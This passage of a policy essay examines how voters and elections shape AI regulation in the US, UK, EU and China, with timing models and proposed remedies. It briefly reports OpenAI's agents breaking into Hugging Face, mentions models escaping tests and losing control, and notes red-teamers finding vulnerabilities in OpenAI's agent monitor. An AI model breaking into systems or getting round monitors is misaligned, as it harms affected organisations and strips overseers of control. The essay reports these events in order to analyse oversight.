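Stopping preemption is the most valuable item on this list because it needs no one else's cooperation and keeps the state laws in force unless a court strikes them down. But Democrats might not do it. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI, and her bill would preempt some state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak.

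Subpoenas could help voters a lot, because voters now depend on companies' own accounts of what went wrong. In September, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Committees with Democratic chairs could investigate the other companies too, and ask officials what they did with the confidential reports they received.

Congress has several AI bills it could pass. Besides Warner's bill and the Obernolte–Trahan bill, Mollenkamp and Behrmann describe one by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Another, from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

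Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Democrats held 47 seats before the election and would have had to gain 13 to reach 60 alone, so they need Republican votes to get a bill to Trump. Hawley would be an obvious Republican to recruit, since he wants mandatory testing of AI before release.

Supporters of AI standards may have their best chance if they attach them to a bill that Trump can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. He did veto the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it left social media companies' legal protections in place, but Congress overrode him for the only time in his first term. Many Republicans voted to override him because they already supported the defence bill, and few of them are yet as committed to AI standards.

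### Slow feedback or symbolic concessions?

One reading of this history is that public opinion is influencing government decisions, but slowly. California's governor vetoed one safety bill and signed another a year later. New York followed within three months. The Senate abandoned a moratorium that the House had passed. Trump first mocked the idea of guardrails, then signed an accord. According to the text quoted by Bennett and Mollenkamp, it "may make sense to codify" the accord's steps later. The executive then added deadlines. On this reading, the elections of November 2026 have only begun to take effect, and a law in 2027 or 2028 would be normal for a slow system.

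The Center for AI Policy made a similar argument two weeks after the SB 1047 veto, writing that public support often comes years before action. Its examples included term limits and universal health insurance, but these also show that support doesn't guarantee action. Both have been popular for decades, and the US still has neither congressional term limits nor universal coverage.

Murray Edelman's *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) explains how a government might seem responsive without being so. He argued that a large, unorganised public often settles for reassurance, while small organised groups hold out for tangible benefits. In his account, the public relaxes after a regulatory law passes, but the industry keeps negotiating over what the law means. The RAISE Act's amendments and the accord's lack of penalties both fit this theory.

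The state laws are more than symbolic. A developer that hides a serious incident from California's officials breaks the law and can be fined, even if the fine is small compared with its revenue. So far the federal concessions are much closer to the symbolic measures Edelman described. Johnson praised the accord's "robust internal controls" on the day he declined to commit to any legislation, and Sacks credited Trump with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety.

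A symbolic concession may be worse than none if voters mistake it for real regulation. In the thermostat model, people demand less regulation once they think the government has provided more. Someone who hears on the news that AI companies have hired safety auditors could reasonably stop worrying, without learning that the auditors have no deadline and the companies face no penalty. Annenberg could test this by asking again in early 2027 whether the government has done too little. If fewer people said yes and no new law had passed, that would mean the accord had reduced demand for regulation without constraining anyone.

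Edelman's theory would be less convincing if an auditor's findings led a company to hold back a model, or if the White House publicly named a company that missed the 31 December deadline.

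## How does public opinion reach AI policy outside the United States?

The American president and Congress can blame each other when the country has no AI law, because Congress has to pass a bill and the president can veto it. A British prime minister usually has nobody else to blame, because the governing party holds a majority in the House of Commons and can pass most of the laws it wants. The European Union spreads power more widely than the United States does, and China's leaders never face a competitive national election. If more direct voter control over the executive brought policy closer to what most people want, Britain's AI policy should have come closest to public opinion.

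### Britain's missing AI bill

Labour won the UK's July 2024 general election with 34% of the vote and 63% of the seats. Its manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, ministers promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

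The UK government then delayed its AI bill by at least a year. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a larger bill that would also cover copyright. In December 2025 the technology minister in effect ruled out any general AI bill for the foreseeable future, as Hersey (2025) reported for the news service MLex. The King's Speech of May 2026 listed 37 bills but no plans to regulate AI further, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. One of the 37 would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted that the government had repeatedly committed to some form of AI legislation.

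Public opinion doesn't explain the retreat. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes the best British survey, which used a randomly selected panel in November 2024. Of the more than 3,500 people surveyed, 72% said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government’s hands off approach, survey finds* (2025). Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* reports that nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could halt the use of seriously harmful AI products.

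The Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that commissioned this survey with the Alan Turing Institute, published another poll a day after the minister dismissed the bill. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reported that 89% of respondents supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Like many of the American questions, the British ones are hard to disagree with. But the polls show no sign that Britons had lost interest in regulation, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that by September 2026 they were becoming more worried about AI.

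### Going through Parliament

Campaigners had no government bill to amend, so they turned to individual lawmakers. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Three days later the campaign group ControlAI published a letter from more than 70 MPs and members of the House of Lords, including 15 former ministers, asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government thought the bill was the wrong approach. The bill was therefore unlikely to become law, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and backbenchers' bills seldom pass without its help.

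Lobbying lawmakers directly is quicker than persuading their constituents first. Because this approach bypasses constituents, the letter is good evidence of what 70 lawmakers thought but poor evidence of what their voters had asked for.

Parliament's committees also pressed for a law. On 14 September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator with power to enforce it. Sobel chairs the committee, so its call was not entirely independent. The committee also wanted a different law from the one in the manifesto, and a government facing demands for several different AI bills can find reasons to reject each. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concentrates on discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI has harmed, and would put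 more responsibility on developers in general.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, where Labour MPs hold seven of the eleven seats, came closer to the manifesto. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on models that companies use internally, and a "power to stop". The next day, more than two years after the manifesto, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru led the first debate in the main Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026).

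A British parliamentary committee can require the government to respond, but not to legislate. The government responded to the human rights committee on 20 November and stressed the role of Britain's existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

### Burnham puts international agreement first

Ministers had already explained why they saw no need to hurry. The AI minister told Parliament that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's break-ins by AI agents, and that no country could deal with such risks alone (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He announced £115 million for biosecurity and incident response. At Labour's conference, he claimed that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he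 would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. Developers who copy material without a licence risk being sued by its owners, but that is not the same as a ban on training.

Burnham changed his tone on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, made up mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees, that people must always keep control of AI. He proposed four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and AI that serves the public good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" while Britain presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. But when MPs asked about an AI bill, he indicated that international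 principles should come first. Business Quarter reported that the government had no timetable for a bill and was aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, although Burnham accepted that governments might have to start sooner.

Britain could set conditions for selling AI models in its own market, as the EU does, without waiting for international agreement. The case for seeking agreement first is still reasonable, because most frontier developers are American and a British law can't stop a company from training a model in California. But waiting lets other governments, which British voters didn't elect, veto British rules. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein AI in, hours before Burnham asked the same assembly for a single set of global principles, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.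 Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control (Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*), although Burnham made human control his first principle two months later.

In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham's account of why he acted starts with the government's AI Security Institute, conversations with other leaders, and people in AI companies who had told him that intervention was needed, not with voters. The institute had just warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee and was questioning him, thought the four principles echoed his committee's report, so Parliament may deserve some credit too. Public worry could have made Burnham more willing to listen to all these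 people, but the events can be explained without it. Large majorities had wanted regulation throughout the two years in which the bill disappeared.

British voters can do little about this before the next general election, due by August 2029. They will then judge a prime minister who did not make the original promise, because Labour changed its leader mid-parliament without an election.

### From a European voter to the Commission

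In the EU, voters are much further from the executive. The European Commission proposes nearly all EU laws and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and nobody votes for it directly. A German who wants strict AI rules can influence it in two ways:

- Through Berlin, voters elect the Bundestag, which elects the chancellor. The chancellor and the 26 other national leaders nominate a Commission president, who decides which commissioner handles technology.
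- Through the European Parliament, voters elect members who approve or reject the president and then the Commission as a whole.

The European Commission is hard to remove. Parliament can dismiss it only as a whole and by a two-thirds majority, and has never done so. If a million citizens petition for a new law, the Commission only has to consider the petition and explain its decision.

The AI Act began in the Commission, which is remote from voters. The Commission consulted the public in 2020, received 1,215 responses from a union of about 450 million people, and proposed the law in April 2021, when few voters were thinking about AI. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the large models behind such chatbots. That November, the French, German and Italian governments argued that developers of these models should follow codes of conduct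 instead. Voters in those three countries had therefore helped elect a Parliament that wanted binding rules for these models, as well as the governments that opposed them. The negotiators kept binding rules, with extra duties for the most powerful models, and Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

### The AI Act as a test of feedback

Pressure to loosen the EU's AI Act came mostly from business and from governments worried about growth. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It proposed delaying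 the rules for AI inside products such as medical devices to as late as August 2028.

The Commission also wanted to drop the duty on companies to make sure their staff understood AI and the requirement to register some systems that their makers had judged not to be high-risk. Earlier in 2025 it had abandoned a separate proposal to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. More than 100 campaign groups and unions objected to the new package. In 2026, Parliament and the national governments nevertheless agreed to a delay.

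American officials mostly disappoint majorities by doing nothing, but in Europe the stricter rules would have taken effect on schedule if officials had done nothing. Postponing them required the Commission, Parliament and the national governments to agree. They did so in less than a year, after taking three years to pass the rules. A long process with many vetoes evidently doesn't protect a popular law if the people holding the vetoes agree with one another.

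It is harder to show that the delay went against public opinion. The Commission's own Eurobarometer survey, *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), found that 84% of people in the member states thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The interviews took place in spring 2024, before the delay was an issue. Germans still preferred safety to innovation in the conjoint experiment of December 2025, a month after the Commission's proposal. Neither survey asked about postponement, and someone who wants careful rules might accept a later start if the standards weren't ready. Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, argues that both Britain and the EU were moving away from what people want, but Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose polls cover Britain.

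The delay also matters less for frontier AI, because the Commission's proposal did not postpone the duties that developers of general-purpose models have had under the Act since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. European governments kept these rules, which mostly bind a few foreign companies, and relaxed the ones that affect the most European businesses.

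European voters last elected a Parliament in June 2024 and will next do so in 2029. The Commission proposed the delay after the 2024 election, so voters have not yet been able to respond to it in a European election. If public opinion works like a thermostat, looser rules should increase demand for strict ones, but checking this would require asking Europeans the same question before and after the change.

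### Complaint without elections in China

Chinese citizens vote directly only for local people's congresses, and the Communist Party controls who can stand. The government still wants to know what people are unhappy about, partly because local officials hide bad news from their superiors. It runs petition offices, telephone hotlines and online message boards, publishes many draft rules for comment, and monitors social media. These channels work rather like the "fire alarms" that McCubbins and Schwartz described for the US Congress, except that only officials decide whether to respond, and citizens can't replace them if they don't.

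For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to a plain request. Counties were considerably more likely to reply when the sender threatened to complain to higher officials or mentioned organising a protest, while claiming to be a loyal party member made no clear difference. So local officials respond to pressure even when voters can't remove them. But they were answering individual requests under existing rules, which is much easier than changing national policy.

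Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) that Chinese censors left up much harsh criticism of the government but removed posts that might bring people together to act. Leaders can therefore learn that many people are angry without those people finding out how many others agree with them.

The clearest example involving AI comes from food delivery in China. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms kept cutting the time allowed for each order, pushing riders to speed and run red lights. After a public outcry, the two largest companies promised within days to give riders more time. National rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require delivery companies to protect workers' pay, hours and rest when assigning orders. The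 timing is consistent with the government responding to the outcry, but it was also tightening its control over technology companies generally in those years and might have written similar rules anyway.

China's internet regulator released draft rules on generative AI for public comment in April 2023 and published the final rules in July. The final version dropped a three-month deadline for retraining models that produced forbidden content, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. Companies and legal scholars are the most likely to comment on such a draft. The regulator did not publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell whether ordinary citizens asked for changes.

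Survey evidence is even weaker. China's national, government-written rules appear to match what Chinese respondents told Lundgren and Tallberg they wanted, and the match is closer than the one between American or British policy and opinion at home. But people may give the answers they think the government wants. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick found that over 90% of respondents supported the party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did when the method hid individual answers. AI regulation is a less dangerous subject than the party, so the distortion is probably smaller. The government also controls much of what citizens read about AI, so it could have produced the agreement by persuading the public instead of following it.

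None of these examples concerns catastrophic risk or loss of control. Language is one obstacle to finding out more. Rost left China out of a comparison of AI oversight because a fair assessment would have required reading Chinese regulations.

### Does a shorter chain bring policy closer to opinion?

| | From people to executive | Where a demand can stop | National or EU rules on frontier developers, December 2026 |
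|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voters elect the Commons, whose majority supports the prime minister | The government decides not to introduce a bill | No dedicated law |
| European Union | Voters elect Parliament and national governments, which together choose the Commission | The Commission makes no proposal, or Parliament or the governments refuse one | Binding duties since August 2025 |
| China | No competitive national election | Officials ignore or censor a complaint | Binding rules on public AI services since 2023, mostly about content and security |

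In these three cases, a shorter chain from public opinion to policy has not produced AI safety rules closer to what the majority wants. Britain has the shortest chain and the weakest law, while the EU has a long chain and a binding law. The United States also has a short chain, since Americans choose their president almost directly, but it has no binding federal law on frontier AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also judged the EU's approach to be the closest to what people wanted in the seven countries they surveyed, although Germany was the only EU member among them.

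The comparison doesn't show that long chains work better, because nobody can isolate the effect of a chain's length from three or four governments that also differ in size, industry, party politics and legal tradition. The Commission began writing its AI law before chatbots were widely known in Europe, so the law's match with public opinion may owe more to the Commission's habit of regulating the single market than to pressure from voters. The EU can also be stricter because few companies would give up a market of 450 million people, whereas Britain has fewer than 70 million and is trying to attract AI investment.

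Differences in public opinion also can't explain why the EU passed a law and Britain did not, since most people in Britain, Germany and America want AI regulated. A better test would compare places where opinion differs but governments face the same decision. The EU's 27 national governments allow this comparison because they all had to take a position on the same delay at about the same time. If governments with more worried publics had resisted the delay more, after allowing for the size of their AI industries, that would be some evidence that voters' views influenced them.

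## Can electoral feedback act in time, and would more of it make AI safer?

Even when few steps separate voters from a government, a complaint takes time to get through, and AI models improve in the meantime. California's frontier AI law gives a fair idea of how long this takes, because almost every step has a public date.

### Thirty-three months in California

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The count below starts with this letter because, although others had warned about AI earlier, it was the first warning after ChatGPT's release to get wide news coverage. The last four dates are from WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) or earlier accounts of the veto.

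| Date | Step | Months since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | The open letter appears | 0 |
| 7 February 2024 | Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 | 11 |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes it | 18 |
| June 2025 | Newsom's experts publish their report | 27 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | 30 |
| 1 January 2026 | Most of SB 53 takes effect | 33 |

All 33 months fell between two elections for governor, in November 2022 and November 2026. Californians who disliked the veto had to wait 25 months for the next one, and term limits kept Newsom off that ballot.

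National elections can add a longer wait. If Americans notice a danger the day after a congressional election, they must wait 24 months to vote again, and the winners take office two months later. If Congress then takes 23 months to get from the first bill to a law in force, as California did, the law takes effect 49 months after people noticed the danger. If voters also need to replace a president they have just elected, it takes about six years.

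Those are the longest waits. A voter who notices the danger halfway through a term waits half as long, and politicians worried about an election may act before it, as the White House did five weeks before the midterms.

### How far models get between elections

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. If that horizon doubles every *d* months, it doubles 24/*d* times in the 24 months between congressional elections.

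Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the length of tasks AI can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow roughly 100-fold in the 24 months between congressional elections (24 ÷ 3.6 = 6.7 doublings). Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so by the next congressional election models would manage tasks that take about two working years. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, which METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025, the growth would be only 11-fold.

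The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and never changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Even so, a 10% change either way would put the growth between elections anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold. The meaning of that growth is less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

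Real work may also be much harder for models than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. Models are also weaker at work that requires judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

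These are good reasons not to expect models to do two years of a scientist's job by 2028. They are less reassuring about safety, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity, where a model gets immediate feedback on whether an attack has worked. Even 11-fold growth could make a rule obsolete if lawmakers based it on what models could do at the last election.

### A finding that came two days after the vote

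The pace of AI progress may still be rising. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If that lasts, two years between elections will bring about as much progress as four years did before. For the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

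METR's main benchmark estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

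Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Voters trying to judge a company's safety promises would have found that figure especially useful.

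METR published its finding on 5 November, two days after the midterms. It probably didn't choose the date to avoid the election, since its team had finished at Anthropic only on 29 October, but voters can't use the finding to choose a Congress until November 2028. Congress could get the redacted evidence much sooner by subpoenaing Anthropic, a proposal Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

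### Why late corrections overshoot

Delay also makes it harder to correct by the right amount, as the bather in the hotel shower found. Suppose AI rules run from 0 to 100 in strictness, the right level is 60, and policy has been at 20 for years. Voters judge the rules by how AI companies behave. New rules take one full term to change that behaviour, so at each election voters are really judging the policy from one election earlier:

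new policy = current policy + *b* × (60 − policy one election earlier)

Here *b* is the share of the apparent gap that voters get the government to close.

| Election | No delay, *b* = 1 | Delay, *b* = 1 | Delay, *b* = 0.5 | Delay, *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 70 | 48 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 53 |
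| 5 | 60 | 20 | 65 | 56 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 60 | 58 |

Without the delay, one election is enough to close the gap. With the delay, voters who try to close the whole gap at once see no improvement by the second election and demand another 40 points. They later find the rules far too strict and cut them back to the starting level. Voters who close a quarter of the gap at each election never overshoot, but they need five elections, or ten years, to get within five points of the right level.

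Real voters are less mechanical than this, and American institutions keep *b* small. Two chambers, the filibuster and the veto prevent wild swings but also slow every correction. Companies add to the delay when they adapt to a rule. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that regulation often moves harm somewhere less visible, so compliance can rise while the danger stays the same.

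Every column in the table is based on the assumption that voters can correct a mistake at a later election. Suppose instead that the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 1% in the first year and doubles each year until a rule takes effect. The total risk before the rule starts is 1% if it takes one year and 14% if it takes four (1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92). These percentages are invented, but whatever the true figures, even a perfect rule would come too late if voters acted only after the catastrophe.

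### Accidents that change policy

Governments sometimes move much faster than California did, usually after a disaster. Congress created a federal agency for airport security ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) calls such disasters focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or show that it is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time. Birkland found that they led to more change where organised experts already had proposals ready. Scientists and engineers were pressing for stronger buildings to withstand earthquakes, while few comparable advocates worked on hurricanes.

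The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, shows that such an event can bring about change, but that the change can be badly directed. A relief valve stuck open, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Much the same thing had happened at a plant in Ohio in September 1977, without serious damage, but nobody had given the operators in Pennsylvania a clear warning.

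A presidential commission reported within seven months of the accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its requirements for training, control rooms and emergency plans, and the plants' owners set up an institute to inspect one another's work. American reactors ran more safely over the following decades. In that sense the accident worked as feedback should, and studies of people living nearby have found no clear harm from the radiation.

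But the public also turned against building more plants, and the commission did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012. The accident was only part of the reason, because utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed. Coal supplied much of the power that those reactors would have produced, and coal smoke kills people every year. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by 2009.

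Voters' influence is easier to see in Germany. Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's reactors in 2010. It suspended the extension in March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident in Japan and two weeks before an important state election, and parliament then voted to close every reactor by 2022. This was a quick response to a danger voters could picture, but it probably made them less safe. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.

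The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the nearest thing AI has had to Three Mile Island. It was alarming, did little lasting damage, and showed that engineers had missed earlier warnings. It differs from Birkland's focusing events because OpenAI knew about it first, and the public could react only once the company chose to disclose it. The political response was then quick. By 30 September, METR's president had given the Senate written testimony on the incident. On 18 November, about four months after the disclosure, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

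### Cautious voters and visible targets

Supporters of stronger public control point out that voters want caution and have no shares in AI companies. Their best evidence comes from California, where Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although most polls showed support for it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill's successor lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied.

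SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI break-in, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acting on its own had clearly raised the risk of critical harm, which might well have included the break-in. But SB 1047 would not have produced a warning in May, because OpenAI's engineers didn't yet understand what they were seeing.

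Supporters can also draw on *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), which argues that people accept rules more readily when an institution they recognise writes and explains them and lets people challenge them. Social media companies gave people new ways to speak and organise, yet faced a backlash over who had authorised them to decide what everyone could see. If Abiri is right, AI rules with public backing should last longer than rules companies write for themselves.

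Opponents can point to how voters have treated other rare disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. A politician who follows those incentives will underspend on prevention, the only thing that helps against irreversible harm.

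Voters also act on what they can see. In November they blocked or restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local votes, none of which required anyone to test a model. *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) similarly found that households pay lower electricity prices in states that elect their electricity regulators than in states that appoint them. Direct control gave voters more of what they wanted on an issue they are reminded of by a monthly bill. They get no such regular reminder of the risk that a frontier model will escape its tests.

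Supporters can fairly reply that neutral experts would rarely be the ones deciding in voters' place. Companies know much more about their models than voters do, but they also have far more money at stake. Voters can demand independent testing without technical knowledge, just as airline passengers can demand it without understanding engines.

The other worry is that voters will come to favor beating China over caution. So far the argument for beating China has swayed Trump more than the public, but voters preferred caution only narrowly when Napolitan's poll question mentioned China taking the lead. A Chinese model that clearly outperformed the American ones could reverse that preference.

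Stronger public control would probably have improved safety in California in 2024, where the choice was between a stricter law and no law. It would do much less in a town voting on a data centre, because the company can train the same model elsewhere. The case for giving voters more power is therefore strongest when they are deciding whether companies must obey safety rules at all, and weakest when they must set the technical target themselves.

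### Acting before the next election

Delay is, in principle, the easiest fault of electoral feedback to fix. A legislature can decide in advance what should happen when a model reaches a measurable level of danger, and authorize an agency to act when it does. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall by a set amount so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. American exchanges halted trading this way four times in March 2020.

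The EU already has a trigger of this kind. EU law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses systemic risk, and the developer takes on extra duties without a new vote. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, though, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. The Commission can change the threshold, but it has to notice the problem first.

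AI companies have also set triggers for themselves, with less convincing results. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A trigger is much weaker when the company it binds also decides whether it has been met.

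Delegation weakens voters' control, since they can't remove the agency's staff if it sets the level badly. A legislature can limit this loss of control by making the agency's powers expire unless legislators renew them.

### Getting better information

Mandatory incident reporting addresses the lack of feedback. California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws that require it, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The OpenAI case suggests that such laws need to cover near misses as well as injuries. OpenAI itself asked California in August to expand SB 53's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026).

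Near misses help only if someone studies them and warns everybody else, which did not happen between Ohio and Pennsylvania. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's decisions about how to run its system to influence AI governance in the rest of America and abroad.

Independent evaluators address a different problem, which is that the public has to take companies' word for how safe they are. For example, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

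METR works inside these companies only with their permission, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could cause it to lose access in future. A law could give evaluators a right of entry and let a regulator, rather than the company, decide what to redact. Congress could also require that the relevant committees receive an unredacted copy. Evaluators still could not stop a model's release, but officials with power over the company would have read their findings.

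### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly tackles uninformed opinion by giving a group of people time to question experts before they make recommendations. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters backed lifting the constitutional ban the following year. Politicians don't always adopt an assembly's recommendations. Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention unfiltered, but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

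Citizens' assemblies on AI have had little effect on governments so far. Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends in early 2024, while it chaired meetings of the EU's national governments. Their recommendations on European AI policy came after negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

A company has come closer to acting on the public's views. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and was about as capable. But participants voted online without the long discussions an assembly holds, and Anthropic was free to ignore their votes.

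An assembly takes months to organise, so it would be a poor way to respond to an accident. It could do more good in quiet periods, by recommending what level of danger should trigger a halt to a model's training or release, and who should have the authority to order the halt. Members would not need to predict which model will reach that level, and the legislature could write their recommendations into law before anyone knows which company the law will affect.
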